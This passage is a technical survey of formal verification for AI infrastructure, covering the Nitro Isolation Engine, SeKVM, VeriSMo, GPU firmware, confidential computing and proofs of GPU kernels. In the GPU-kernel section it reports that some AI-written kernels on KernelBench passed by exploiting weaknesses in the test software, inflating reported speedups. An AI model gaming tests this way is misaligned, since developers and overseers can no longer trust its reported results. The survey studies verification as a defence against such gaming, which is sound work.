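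Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* describes the engine as a separation kernel, a term John Rushby coined in 1981 for a minimal component that only enforces isolation. The Nitro Hypervisor still creates, schedules and migrates virtual machines, but it no longer has privileged access to them. It must call the engine for any operation that touches a guest's state, and the engine checks the request first. According to Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, the engine controls all access to virtual machines' memory, processor registers and I/O devices. It does this mainly through the second-stage table, as Mulligan (2025) explains in *Nitro Isolation Engine*.

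The AWS team defined μRust, a subset of Rust without advanced features such as dynamic dispatch (choosing at run time which function to call). It then gave μRust a precise meaning in Isabelle/HOL and wrote a contract for each function. Each contract has a precondition, which must hold before the function runs, and a postcondition, which must hold afterwards. One contract covers a virtual processor's request to switch itself on. Since the processor must already be on to make the request, the engine has to return the error code `AlreadyOn` and leave everything else unchanged.

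To prove a contract, the team works out the weakest precondition, the least restrictive condition under which the code gives the right result. For the sum `x + y` of two unsigned 64-bit numbers, it is

x + y ≤ 2^64 − 1

since a larger sum would wrap around. The proof then has to show that the contract's precondition implies this condition. The same check would have caught the overflow in Lean's runtime.

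Chong, Dockins and colleagues, in a 2026 conference abstract, group the results into three classes:

- Functional correctness: each verified operation behaves as specified. The contracts also require it to finish, to stay within valid memory and to avoid run-time errors.
- Confidentiality: an observer learns nothing about a guest's private state beyond what the guest may deliberately release. The proof uses the same idea as SeKVM's.
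- Integrity: operations on one virtual machine leave another's private state unchanged.

The model and proofs have grown from about 260,000 lines in December 2025 to about 330,000. A large share of those lines describes the processor, the Rust code and the required properties rather than proving anything about them. Amazon Science's *Isabelle/HOL* reports that a laptop could check a quarter of a million lines in half an hour. Rechecking after a change is therefore quick, although people still have to repair any proof that the change breaks.

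### What the Nitro proof assumes and excludes

The proof assumes that the Rust compiler and the hardware work correctly, and so far it covers only part of the engine. Chong and colleagues report verifying the core calls for managing virtual machines, guest power management, utility calls and some of the code that handles failed memory accesses. They have not yet verified the virtual interrupt controller or the management of PCI devices such as GPUs and network cards.

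| | SeKVM | Nitro Isolation Engine |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Existing Linux KVM | New code written for verification |
| Language | C and Arm assembly | Rust |
| Proof assistant | Rocq | Isabelle/HOL |
| Model and proof | 32,700 lines | About 330,000 lines |
| Memory access by devices | Proved | PCI device management not yet covered |
| Use | Research prototype | Commercial Graviton5 servers |

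For AI infrastructure, the row on devices matters most, and there SeKVM's much shorter proof covers more.

The high-level specification used in the Nitro security proof treats each call to the engine as one indivisible step. This needs justification on a processor with 192 cores, as shown by the function that briefly wrote the wrong page number. A correct lock would not have prevented that leak. AWS proved the engine's locks correct with two other tools, Iris and Verus, and Amazon Science has promised a later article on how the team reasons about concurrent code. Timing channels are also an open question, since AWS's launch post and the conference abstract don't mention them. The SeKVM team explicitly excludes them.

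Saidi says that AWS plans to give third parties access to the code and proofs, which would help them judge these points. So far it has published AutoCorrode, the library of proof tools behind the work. The security firm NCC Group reviewed the Nitro System's design in 2023, three years before the engine's launch.

AWS calls Nitro "the first formally verified cloud hypervisor", but Columbia Engineering (2021) had already called SeKVM the first formally verified system for cloud computing. Amazon Science's narrower claim, that Nitro is the first such hypervisor in a commercial cloud, is easier to defend because SeKVM was a research prototype. The proof applies to the engine, not the whole hypervisor. This is a sensible design because the rest of the hypervisor can't break isolation if the engine checks every request correctly, but AWS has not yet proved that the engine does so for every kind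 of request.

### What AWS says about performance

AWS describes the Nitro Hypervisor's performance as "indistinguishable from bare metal", meaning a server with no hypervisor, but gives no separate figure for the engine. Amazon says M9g servers offer up to 25% better compute performance and 35% faster machine-learning inference than the previous generation. One customer, Honeycomb, measured 36% more throughput per core than on Graviton4 in a six-month test, according to InfoQ (2026).

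These figures show that customers can use the engine and still get a faster server than before, but not how much the engine slows the server, because the processor changed at the same time. A fair test would run the same workloads on Graviton5 with and without the engine, which customers cannot do because it is always on. The Nitro System also moves storage and network processing onto separate cards, which should reduce how often a guest needs the hypervisor. A low overhead is therefore plausible, and SeKVM's measurements also suggest it.

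### GPU and Trainium servers

The first servers with the engine are the general-purpose M9g and M9gd. In its launch announcements, AWS limits the engine to Graviton5 and names no server with GPUs or with Trainium, its own AI chip. Wilson (2026), in *Overview of the AWS Nitro System*, says that AWS enforces confidentiality across AI accelerators "by design", but this is a claim about the architecture rather than a theorem.

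Extending the proof to GPU servers would take substantial work. The proof relies on a model of the Graviton5 processor, while most GPU servers have x86 processors. It would also need to cover PCI devices, including the GPUs.

The engine can still protect the parts of an AI service that run on ordinary processors, such as gateways, data preparation and sandboxes for code written by AI agents. These parts are also where different customers are most likely to share a machine. A company that rents a whole eight-GPU server doesn't share it with other customers, so its main concern is whether the provider's own software can access the model weights.

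### Verified modules inside confidential virtual machines

Confidential computing removes the hypervisor from the trusted computing base. On AMD processors with this feature, the hardware encrypts each virtual machine's memory and keeps its own record of each page's owner. If the hypervisor pointed virtual machine A's page table at a page belonging to virtual machine B, A would get an error or unreadable data instead of the key B stored there.

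The guest then needs another source for services the hypervisor used to provide, such as safe storage for secrets. A small security module can provide them from inside the virtual machine, at a higher privilege level than the guest's OS kernel. A bug in this module would expose everything the hardware protects. VeriSMo, which a team led by Microsoft researchers presented in 2024, is a verified module of this kind for AMD processors. It checks which code may run, records measurements of the running system and manages secrets. The team wrote it in Rust and used Verus to prove its functional correctness and the confidentiality and integrity of the virtual machine.

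The VeriSMo module was difficult to verify because the hypervisor is now the attacker, and it can interrupt the module or change the state of memory between any two instructions. The proof has two layers, one for interference from the hypervisor and one for the module's own code running on several cores. Verification revealed a subtle confidentiality requirement that was missing from AMD's specification for such modules. VeriSMo performed about as well as a comparable module written in C.

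VeriSMo's guarantees depend on the processor's encryption and ownership checks, and researchers have repeatedly found side channels in hardware of this type. The guarantees also do not extend beyond the virtual machine's protected memory, so a GPU needs its own protection before the guest can safely send it weights or prompts.

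## Accelerator drivers, firmware and confidential computing

A GPU has its own memory, control processors and system software, and it can read and write the server's memory without involving the CPU. A proof about the OS kernel or the hypervisor leaves most of this out.

### What the driver and the firmware do

The part of the CUDA driver that runs in the OS kernel starts the GPU and manages its memory. It has full privileges, so a bug in it can expose everything else in the same virtual machine.

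On recent NVIDIA GPUs, this part of the driver sends high-level commands to the GPU System Processor (GSP), a small processor on the GPU whose firmware turns them into hardware settings. According to RISC-V International's *How NVIDIA Shipped One Billion RISC-V Cores In 2024* (2025), the GSP can access everything in the GPU, including its memory. A flaw in its firmware could therefore expose the weights and the KV cache even if all the software on the CPU were correct. Each NVIDIA chipset contains 10 to 40 such control cores, all using the RISC-V instruction set.

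*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez et al., 2025) traces how an H100 GPU starts. The driver places the GSP firmware in ordinary memory, and another processor on the GPU checks NVIDIA's signature before the firmware can run. A valid signature shows that the firmware came from NVIDIA, but the firmware may still have bugs.

### Direct memory access

With direct memory access (DMA), the driver gives the device an address and a length, and the device fetches the data itself, so the CPU isn't kept busy copying large amounts of data. The device's requests bypass the page tables that confine programs, so the OS kernel cannot check each one.

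The two tenants in the previous section were virtual machine A, with host pages 3 and 7, and virtual machine B, with pages 8 and 5. If the cloud provider assigns a GPU to A, an attacker in A can tell the GPU to copy page 8. The GPU doesn't use A's second-stage table, so the absence of page 8 from that table doesn't prevent the copy. The IOMMU can prevent it, because it looks up each address from the device in a separate table. If that table lists only pages 3 and 7, the request fails. Among seL4, SeKVM and the Nitro Isolation Engine, only SeKVM has a proof that covers this case.

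The IOMMU does not check whether the driver uses the permitted pages correctly. If a driver reuses a buffer while a network card is still writing to it, the card overwrites the new data. A proof that rules this out must model the device and the processor running at the same time.

Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, modeled xv6, a small Unix-like teaching kernel, running on hardware in which eight processor cores and a disk controller with DMA can take steps in any order. AI agents helped write the proof, which has 1.6 million lines of Rocq for 6,657 lines of C and assembly. The project took 102 days and uncovered 11 bugs in xv6. The theorem does not rule out one process learning another's data, and it relies on the researchers' own model of the disk controller.

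Proving only the riskiest functions takes less work. *Combining Type Checking and Formal Verification for Lightweight OS Correctness* (2025) describes a driver for an Intel network card in which the compiler's type checks rule out many errors in communicating with the device. Formal proof covers the functions that set up the memory the driver shares with the card.

Either method would be hard for outsiders to apply to an NVIDIA GPU. NVIDIA has published the source code for the part of its driver that runs in the OS kernel, but the GPU's firmware and the CUDA libraries remain closed. Gu and colleagues also found no public specification of the GPU's control registers, so an outsider would have to guess much of the device model.

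### NVIDIA's SPARK firmware

NVIDIA has verified some of this firmware using SPARK, a subset of the Ada programming language designed for proof. Programmers write contracts, as they did for the Nitro Isolation Engine, and automated tools try to prove that the code satisfies them. For a procedure that copies `n` bytes into a 4,096-byte buffer, the contract might require `n ≤ 4096`. The tools must then prove that every SPARK caller respects this limit and that the procedure never writes outside the buffer.

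Most public detail comes from AdaCore's *NVIDIA*, a case study by the company that sells SPARK tools. It distinguishes two levels of proof:

- Absence of run-time errors rules out overflows, out-of-range memory accesses and similar faults. NVIDIA seeks this for its most critical components.
- Functional correctness is the stronger level. NVIDIA uses it for root-of-trust applications, which check other software before it runs, and for parts of an isolation kernel in an embedded operating system.

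For example, the function `same` returns True without a run-time error when an attacker sends an empty key, so a proof at the lower level would not reveal the problem.

NVIDIA's SPARK code includes checks on the GPU firmware image, parts of the boot code built into the hardware, and secure monitor firmware. The company began with a three-month trial in late 2018, in which a small team converted nearly all the code of two applications from C to SPARK. NVIDIA had five developers trained in SPARK at the end of the trial and more than fifty by mid-2022. One manager had expected SPARK to double development time, but called its effect on schedules "a minor annoyance" for small, isolated components. The case study gives no person-years or line counts, so the effort cannot be compared with seL4's.

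An NVIDIA engineer compared SPARK modules with equivalent C and found almost identical machine code and no difference in performance. Because the team had proved the required properties, it could leave run-time checks switched off.

SPARK components still depend on the C code they call and the hardware they run on. An NVIDIA speaker quoted in Bristol's *Proving Safety at Scale* explained that when SPARK code calls C, the tools can prove that the call meets the C function's precondition, but engineers have to test whether the function delivers the promised result. AdaCore's *When the RISC-V ISA is the Weakest Link* (2021) recounts how testers attacking NVIDIA's SPARK firmware found a vulnerability in the RISC-V instruction set instead. The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) reports an attack that defeated a workstation GPU's memory error correction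 and took full control of the host.

None of these accounts describes a proof of the complete GSP firmware or of the driver on the CPU. The GSP also runs a separation kernel, which isolates virtual machines that share a GPU. AdaCore's "isolation kernel" may be the same software, but the case study doesn't confirm this.

### The Container Toolkit flaw

A serious flaw in 2025 was in NVIDIA's Container Toolkit, which is separate from the driver and firmware and gives containers access to the GPU. A container packages a program with its libraries but shares the host's OS kernel. One of the toolkit's set-up steps runs on the host with full privileges.

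Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* explains that this privileged step accepted settings from the container image, which a customer may have written. A malicious image could use those settings to make the step run the attacker's code. On a server shared by several customers, the attacker could then reach the other customers' data and models. The flaw received a severity score of 9.0 out of 10, and NVIDIA published a security bulletin about it in July 2025.

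Since no memory corruption was involved, neither a memory-safe language nor a proof of the absence of run-time errors would have caught the flaw. A proof about Linux would not have helped either, because Linux correctly gave the toolkit's process the privileges it was entitled to. The property to prove was that the image cannot influence which code the privileged step runs. For any two images i₁ and i₂:

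privileged code run for i₁ = privileged code run for i₂

This is the same kind of comparison between two runs as in the confidentiality theorems for seL4 and SeKVM. It could have exposed the flaw if someone had specified it and modelled how Linux passes settings to a new process. A verified hypervisor could have limited the damage if each customer had a separate virtual machine. Wiz likewise recommends a stronger barrier than containers, such as virtualisation.

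### How confidential computing works on a GPU

In confidential computing, the CPU encrypts a virtual machine's memory to shield it from the host, so a GPU cannot fetch usable data from it by DMA. Gu and colleagues describe how data reaches an H100 instead:

1. The driver inside the virtual machine encrypts the data with a key it shares with the GPU.
2. It places the encrypted data in a staging buffer, in memory that the host can also read.
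3. The GPU copies the data by DMA and decrypts it into a protected region of its own memory.

A firewall on the GPU blocks the host from that region and from most control registers. When the researchers read the whole register space from the host, 7.94% of reads returned non-zero values in normal mode, compared with 0.02% in confidential mode. The host could still read 1,042 fields in confidential mode, and NVIDIA has not explained what most of them do.

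They also found that the driver encrypts the contents of its commands to the GSP but not most of the accompanying bookkeeping data. A hostile host could alter that data to reorder, repeat or drop commands. They reported their findings to NVIDIA. They could not determine whether the main CUDA data path is secure, because that software is closed-source.

The protection also depends on the GPU generation. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) note in *Confidential LLM Inference* that the H100 encrypts neither its own memory nor NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs. They say that the next generation, Blackwell, encrypts both.

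### Attestation and the key to the weights

The owner of secret data needs evidence of what is running on a confidential machine before sending the data to it. Attestation provides this evidence in a signed report. NVIDIA builds a unique secret key into each GPU. The GPU uses a second key, certified by the first, to sign a list of measurements, which are cryptographic hashes of its firmware and configuration. A verifier traces the signature back to NVIDIA and compares the measurements with NVIDIA's published values. The CPU provides similar evidence about the virtual machine.

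Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) uses attestation to control access to model weights. The design has three parts: an inference service, a procedure for encrypting the model, and an environment for building the software. The inference service runs a loader program inside an enclave, the protected environment where decryption takes place. To load a model:

1. The loader fetches the encrypted weights from ordinary storage.
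2. It sends a key service an attestation report containing a fresh public key.
3. The key service checks the report and uses that public key to encrypt the key to the weights.
4. The loader decrypts the key, and with it the weights, inside the enclave.

Users can similarly protect their prompts by encrypting them so that only the attested enclave can read them. Some accelerators, such as the H100, support this protection themselves. A system can instead attach an ordinary accelerator to the CPU's enclave, but data then travels to the accelerator unencrypted, and the paper calls this arrangement "not airtight".

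If the key service runs in the model owner's cloud account, an attacker who takes over an administrator's login can change the service's rules and decrypt the weights. The paper's strictest option, which is harder to build, places the key service inside the enclave.

### What confidential computing costs

Chrapek and colleagues measured a 4% to 8% loss of throughput on an H100 running Llama 2 7B with confidential computing enabled. The loss shrank as batches and inputs grew, and *EnclaveX* (2026) reports the same trend on the newer H200.

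The best data on Blackwell comes from Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, who work for the vendor Confidential.ai. They ran the same workloads on the same server with confidential computing on and off. Each piece of work that the CPU submitted to the GPU took about 12 microseconds longer with protection on. In one vLLM test, a step normally took 4.51 milliseconds and needed about 185 submissions. The overhead formula from the first section gives

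185 × 12 µs / 4.51 ms ≈ 49%

which is close to the measured 50%. Larger batches spread this cost over more tokens, and CUDA graphs reduce the number of submissions. The unmodified version of SGLang, another inference engine, had a different problem. It stalled while encrypted results returned to the CPU, until the researchers moved that work to a separate thread.

| Workload on Blackwell B200 GPUs | GPUs | Cost of protection |
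|---|---|---|
| Inference, unmodified SGLang | 1 | 34–39% less throughput |
| Inference, patched SGLang with full CUDA graphs | 1 | Under 1% in most tests |
| Inference, large model, patched | 4 | About 1.5% |
| Inference, large model, patched | 8 | About 3% |
| Training | 8 | 10–13% |

The multi-GPU inference figures are for answers of about 2,000 tokens. With 256-token answers, the loss on eight GPUs was about 14%, because processing the prompt requires heavy encrypted traffic between GPUs. One training run with 8-bit arithmetic took 24% longer.

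All these tests used a single server. With confidential mode on, a network card cannot transfer data directly to or from GPU memory, so traffic between servers must pass through the CPUs. Chrapek and colleagues cite a limit of 3 GB/s for this route on H100 systems, compared with 40 GB/s without protection. Large training runs depend on this traffic, so the 10–13% figure probably understates their overhead on current hardware.

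### Attestation needs proof, and proof needs attestation

Attestation uses a hash to identify the program a machine has loaded, but that program can still have bugs. For example, an attested copy of vLLM with the old vulnerability could send one user the answer meant for another.

Outdated software is particularly dangerous because an old loader with a known flaw still produces a genuine attestation report. If the key service still accepts its hash, an attacker can start the old loader, exploit the flaw and obtain the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore advise withdrawing access whenever an enclave is retired.

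A proof has the opposite limitation, since it applies to a particular program and cannot show that a remote machine is running it. Let h be the program's hash and S its specification. The two techniques fit together as follows:

- Attestation: the machine loaded the program with hash h.
- Proof: the program with hash h meets S.
- Conclusion: the program on that machine meets S, as long as the assumptions behind both hold.

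The proof and the hash have to refer to the same bytes. Kaashoek and Zeldovich's theorem is about the compiled xv6 file, so a verifier could use that file's hash directly. VeriSMo's proof is about Rust source code, so it doesn't cover the compiled binary. Reproducible builds, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend, partly address this by letting several parties compile the same source and check that they get identical files, though they still have to trust the compiler.

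The protocol that delivers the evidence can also be flawed. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research on attested TLS, which combines attestation with the standard protocol for encrypted connections. A client could verify a genuine server and still encrypt its data for an attacker's machine. The researchers tested seven ways to tie the evidence to the connection, and none prevented this. The standards group responsible is now adding formal verification to its work.

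Attackers with physical access can forge attestation reports. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) did this on Intel processors with a cheap device on the memory bus. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD says it plans no fix for an earlier memory-bus attack because its protection does not cover physical attacks. Intel (2025) takes the same position. Keeping such devices out of the servers is therefore up to the data centre's operator, which may be the company that confidential computing is meant to guard against.

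## Proofs about GPU kernels

A bug in a GPU kernel can make a model's output wrong even if the OS kernel, driver and firmware all work correctly. AI models now write GPU kernels, and developers usually accept one if its output matches that of a reference program on test inputs. Some generated GPU kernels pass by exploiting weaknesses in the tests. *LARK* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happened on KernelBench, a benchmark in which models write GPU kernels equivalent to given PyTorch programs. Some entries appeared to run 50 to 120 times faster than the originals because they exploited the test software. Without the affected tasks, the reported overall speedup fell from 3.13x to 1.49x.

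### Threads, blocks and barriers

A GPU kernel is a piece of code that thousands of threads run at once. Each thread has a number, `tid`, which it uses to find its share of the data. The threads form blocks, typically of 128 to 1,024 threads. Each block has a small, fast shared memory, and all blocks can access the GPU's much larger global memory. On NVIDIA hardware, a block consists of warps of 32 threads.

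GPU threads can run at different speeds, so one thread may read a value before another has finished updating it. *The GPUVerify Method* (Donaldson, 2014) gives an example in which each thread adds another thread's number to its own.

```
A[tid] = A[tid] + A[tid + offset]
```

If `offset` is 1, thread 0 reads `A[1]` while thread 1 writes to it, so thread 0 may get the old value or the new one. This is a data race, which occurs when two threads access the same location, at least one of them writes, and no barrier separates the accesses. A barrier is an instruction at which each thread waits until every thread in its block has arrived, so adding one between the read and the write removes the race.

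```
temp = A[tid + offset]
barrier()
A[tid] = A[tid] + temp
```

Barriers can themselves cause a bug called barrier divergence, which occurs when threads of one block reach different barriers, or reach the same barrier after different numbers of loop iterations. *GPUVerify* (Betts, Chong and colleagues, 2012) reports that a short program with this bug gave four different results on processors from NVIDIA, AMD, ARM and Intel.

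Testing often misses races because a given GPU tends to run threads in much the same order every time. A kernel with a race can therefore work on the developer's machine and fail on the next generation of hardware. *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (Driscoll, Dubey et al., 2025) reports races in three of the seven versions of a summation program in a widely cited NVIDIA tutorial. Those versions relied on the threads of a warp executing in lockstep, which NVIDIA no longer guarantees.

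Verifiers try to prove three properties of a GPU kernel, from weakest to strongest:

- It has no data races or barrier divergence, so its result does not depend on timing.
- It is memory-safe, so no thread reads or writes outside the arrays it may use.
- It computes the same output as a simpler reference program for every allowed input.

A GPU kernel that sets every element of its output to zero can easily have the first two properties but will rarely have the third.

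### Why checking two threads is enough

Threads can interleave in a huge number of ways. Four threads with three instructions each already have 369,600 possible orders. GPUVerify, a tool from Imperial College London and Microsoft Research, avoids this explosion in three steps:

1. It splits the code at the barriers. An access before a barrier can't race with one after it, so the tool can check each stretch separately.
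2. It checks only one order of execution within each stretch. If any order contains a race, every order does.
3. It gives two threads the symbolic numbers s and t, assumes only that these are valid and different, and tries to prove that the two threads never conflict.

Two threads are enough because a race involves two threads, and s and t can stand for any pair. In the corrected example, both threads only read `A` before the barrier. After it, thread s uses only `A[s]` and thread t uses only `A[t]`. Since s ≠ t, there is no race, however many threads the block has. In the first version, thread s writes `A[s]` while thread t reads `A[t + offset]`, and these conflict whenever s = t + offset.

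The remaining threads may have written values that s and t read later, so GPUVerify assumes that every read from shared or global memory could return any value. The possible values include the real one, so a successful proof remains valid. However, the assumption causes false alarms, for example when a GPU kernel stores a position in shared memory and later writes to that position. GPUVerify automatically verified 49 of the 71 GPU kernels that Betts and colleagues set aside for evaluation.

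Splitting code at block-wide barriers no longer suits the most important AI workloads. Tensor cores, the GPU's units for matrix multiplication, synchronise a single warp rather than a whole block, and Driscoll and colleagues point out that the method is unsound for such code. Their tool, VOLTA, instead records which threads have synchronised since the last access to each memory location.

### Memory safety through permissions

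VerCors, a verifier for concurrent programs, can prove race freedom and memory safety together. Threads share a total permission of 1 for each memory location. A thread needs the full 1 to write and any fraction above zero to read, so no thread can write to a location while another is using it. A contract lists the permissions each thread needs, and VerCors must prove that the permissions for each location never add up to more than 1 and that every access stays inside its array.

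Writing these contracts takes expertise. *ProofWright* (Chatterjee, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2025) has an AI model write them and revise them when VerCors reports errors. The method was tested on 100 GPU kernels that Claude 4 Sonnet had written for KernelBench's single-operation problems. VerCors verified 74 as memory-safe and race-free. Another 17 failed because the automated solver behind VerCors was unstable, so trivial changes to the code could decide whether a proof succeeded. In the last 9, the model could not work out the permissions. The model used a written guide that it had compiled from worked examples and its own successes. When its instructions included neither this guide nor worked examples, VerCors verified none of the kernels.

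The same team found a race in a GPU kernel written by GPT-4.1. Each thread processed four numbers, and when the input length was not a multiple of four, several blocks wrote the leftover results to the same place. The kernel had passed its unit tests, and NVIDIA's race detector did not find the error.

Out-of-bounds reads can be equally hard to notice. Driscoll and colleagues found code in which 64 threads read from an array of 48 elements. On three generations of NVIDIA GPUs, the extra reads returned zeros and raised no error. VOLTA rejected the code because nothing guarantees that future GPUs will behave the same way.

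### Why equality is hard to prove

Computers round most results of arithmetic on fractional numbers. In the common 32-bit format, neighbouring numbers near 10^8 are 8 apart, so 10^8 + 1 rounds back to 10^8. The order of operations can therefore change the answer:

(10^8 + 1) − 10^8 = 0

(10^8 − 10^8) + 1 = 1

In a fast GPU kernel, each thread adds up part of a sum, and the threads then combine their parts. This changes the order of the additions, so even a correct kernel will almost never match its reference bit for bit.

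One response is to prove a limit on the difference. The standard bound on the rounding error in a sum of n numbers is approximately

(n − 1) · 2^−24 · (|x₁| + … + |xₙ|)

For the three numbers above, this gives a correct but useless bound of about 24, while the true answer is 1. Driscoll and colleagues reject worst-case bounds because contrived inputs can make the error enormous.

A verifier has two options. It can treat the numbers as exact real numbers, so that reordering operations makes no difference, and leave rounding to tests. Or it can model 32-bit arithmetic exactly and accept only GPU kernels that round the same way as the reference.

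### Equality over the real numbers

VOLTA takes the first option. It compares an optimised GPU kernel with a simple one, both in PTX, the low-level language that NVIDIA's compiler translates CUDA code into. It runs each kernel on symbols instead of numbers, so every output becomes a formula. One run covers all possible thread orders because, as the team proved in the proof assistant Agda, they all lead to the same result if there are no races.

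Softmax, which turns a list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1, illustrates the comparison. The simple version computes

yᵢ = e^(xᵢ) / (e^(x₁) + … + e^(xₙ))

FlashAttention, a fast method for a step that language models perform constantly, subtracts the largest score M from every exponent to avoid overflow:

yᵢ = e^(xᵢ − M) / (e^(x₁ − M) + … + e^(xₙ − M))

Every term now contains the factor e^(−M), which cancels. VOLTA rewrites both formulas in a standard form and checks whether they match. Z3, a widely used general-purpose solver, could prove such equalities for attention only when the two formulas were already identical.

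The method works only on GPU kernels with fixed array sizes and no decisions that depend on the data. This rules out kernels that select the largest values in a list, which some language models use to decide which parts of the network process a token. In its evaluation, the team checked only the first block of each kernel and assumed the other blocks behaved the same way. The race over leftover numbers was between blocks, so this kind of check would have missed it.

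LARK, published in November 2026, compares a GPU kernel directly with its PyTorch reference and does the whole proof in Lean:

1. A fixed translator converts the GPU kernel's text into Lean data. Another program converts the data back, and the result must match the original text byte for byte.
2. The translator generates proofs that the GPU kernel has no races. An AI model attempts any that fail.
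3. The model divides the program into segments, for instance by turning repeated instructions into one loop, and proves that this version behaves identically.
4. The model proves that the segmented version computes the same result as the reference.

The translator and the task fix the theorem in advance, so the model can't substitute an easier one. Zhang and colleagues also deliberately introduced 42 small errors into GPU kernels that LARK had verified, and LARK rejected every altered version.

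The team then tried LARK on ten production GPU kernels from vLLM and other open-source projects. LARK verified nine and found a race in the tenth, where a thread reads a value that another thread may be changing. The race is harmless because the code discards that value, but LARK accepts no races. However, the team had to rewrite every kernel to suit LARK, and most of the rewrites changed the kernel's meaning in some way. For example, one vLLM routine for multiplying compressed 4-bit weights lost the step that decompresses them, so its proof does not apply to the code that vLLM ships.

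### Exact floating-point results

In *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe*, Browne, Lee and Salvi (2026) model 32-bit arithmetic exactly. Their system uses fixed programs to translate both the PyTorch reference and the CUDA code into Lean. An automated solver tries to prove the two equal, and an AI model takes over if the solver fails. VerCors separately checks for races and memory errors.

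Modeling floating-point arithmetic exactly exposes errors that don't appear when a proof treats the values as real numbers. For example, ReLU, a common operation in neural networks, replaces negative numbers with zero. Claude Opus 5 implemented it by returning 0 if `y < 0` and `y` otherwise. But floating-point arithmetic has two zeros, and −0 is not less than 0, so the code returned −0 where the reference returns +0. This difference is usually harmless, although dividing 1 by the two zeros gives opposite infinities.

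A mistake in softmax could matter more. GPT-5.6 Terra, the other model in the study, wrote a kernel that finds the largest score using a CUDA function that ignores NaN, the value that marks an invalid result. The PyTorch reference passes NaN on, so the kernel could hide a failure that PyTorch would reveal.

Lean has no exact description of how NVIDIA's functions round exponentials, so the system treats the exponential as an unknown function and requires the PyTorch program and the GPU kernel to apply it to the same numbers. The proof then holds for any exponential function, provided that both programs use the same one. CUDA's faster, less accurate version counts as a different function.

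This strictness limits optimisation because the order of additions is part of the specification. A matrix multiplication that splits its sums among threads would fail the check unless rounding happened to produce the same result. The researchers say they were not trying to produce fast GPU kernels.

### The meaning of PTX, and what else to trust

A proof about PTX code needs a mathematical definition of PTX. According to Browne and colleagues, earlier formal work described how PTX memory accesses behave. LARK's Lean model adds definitions of what each supported instruction does to registers and memory, where threads wait for one another, and how tensor-core operations combine a whole warp's data. Zhang and colleagues tested each definition against a real GPU on random inputs. They found that they had defined an instruction for 2^x as e^x, a mistake no proof assistant could have caught.

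Most of the model also serves CUDA and HIP, AMD's counterpart to CUDA. Adding CUDA took at most 39 person-days.

The four systems give AI models different jobs and leave different things to trust.

| System | What an AI model writes for the proof | What checks it | What remains to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOLTA | Nothing | VOLTA itself | VOLTA's code, the reference GPU kernel, similar behaviour of all blocks |
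| ProofWright | Contracts and Rocq proofs | VerCors and Rocq | VerCors and its solver, the match between contract and reference |
| Browne and colleagues | Contracts, and proofs where the solver fails | Lean, a solver and VerCors | Both translators, the solvers, VerCors |
| LARK | Segments and Lean proofs | Lean | The PTX model, the Lean version of the PyTorch reference |

The weakest point in ProofWright is the contract. The system proves in Rocq that a formula equals the PyTorch reference, and then an AI model translates the formula into a contract for VerCors. Only a person checks that translation. In the paper's example, the formula for ReLU is (x + |x|)/2, which correctly gives 2 for x = 2 and 0 for x = −2. The printed contract and CUDA code both omit the brackets and compute x + |x|/2, which gives 3 and −1. This may be a misprint, but VerCors would still accept the code because it does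 what its contract requires.

All four systems also rely on NVIDIA's closed-source software to translate PTX into the instructions the chip runs. For seL4, translation validation removed the need to trust the compiler on some processors, but no equivalent exists for NVIDIA's translation step.

### Success rates and costs

| System | GPU kernels proved equal to their reference | Out-of-bounds access covered | Time or cost |
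|---|---|---|---|
| VOLTA | All race-free GPU kernels in its equality tests | Yes, in the block checked | Under 3 minutes each |
| ProofWright | 14 of 100 | Yes | About 3 minutes each |
| Browne and colleagues, with Claude Opus 5 | 30 of 30, of which 22 also proved safe | Yes, for those proved safe | About 18 minutes per problem |
| LARK, with GLM 5.3 | 10 of 12 single operations in PTX | No | About $73 per proof |
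| LARK, with Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 of 5 combined operations in PTX | No | About 107 million input tokens each |

These rates aren't directly comparable, because the teams chose different problems. ProofWright's 14 successes are all simple cases in which each thread computes one output. The 30 problems for Browne and colleagues' system were all ones its translators could handle. Of that system's results, 22 is the more meaningful, because the equality proof covers a sequential version of the code and applies to the parallel version only if the parallel version has no races. GPT-5.6 Terra completed both proofs for 11 problems.

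The AI model made a large difference to LARK too. GLM 5.3 proved only one of the five combined operations that Opus 5.5 proved. The $73 cost for GLM 5.3 is an average over PTX and CUDA and includes failed attempts.

On an H100, LARK's verified PTX code was on average 1.46 times as fast as the best vendor library, across the 14 operations for which one existed. For multiplying batches of matrices, NVIDIA's library was about 1.3 times as fast as LARK's code because it uses newer instructions that copy and multiply data in the background. LARK rejects code that uses these instructions, bf16 (a 16-bit number format that many language models use) or any 8-bit format. It therefore cannot yet verify some of the GPU kernels that matter most to a large AI company.

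### What a verified GPU kernel prevents

These proofs are most useful against silent errors in generated code. Driscoll and colleagues give the example of an optimisation that omits a step limiting extreme values. The resulting code may pass every test and still make the model less accurate. In training, such an error could distort the gradients for weeks without causing a crash. The same tools can check GPU kernels that a compiler produces, as VOLTA has done for matrix multiplication.

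Bounds proofs also matter for security, because an inference engine such as vLLM keeps many users' KV caches in the same GPU memory, and a GPU kernel that reads past the end of one user's data might return another user's. LARK's equality proof would not rule this out, because its model gives every program unlimited memory. That would take a separate bounds proof from a tool such as VerCors.

Both kinds of proof assume that the calling software supplies the right addresses, so neither would have stopped the attack that sent Alice's answer to Bob. Correct matrix multiplication also doesn't make a model honest or harmless, since a dangerous model performs the same multiplications as a safe one, only with different weights.

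## Verified compilers and checks on machine-learning compilers

A compiler can silently turn a correct program into an incorrect one. This error, called miscompilation, can invalidate anything proved about the source code. Researchers can rule it out by proving the compiler correct once or by checking its output every time, and they have done both for ordinary languages such as C. The compilers that translate AI models into code for GPUs and other accelerators have much weaker checks. In 2025, a fault in one of them degraded the answers that Anthropic's Claude gave.

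### What a verified compiler guarantees

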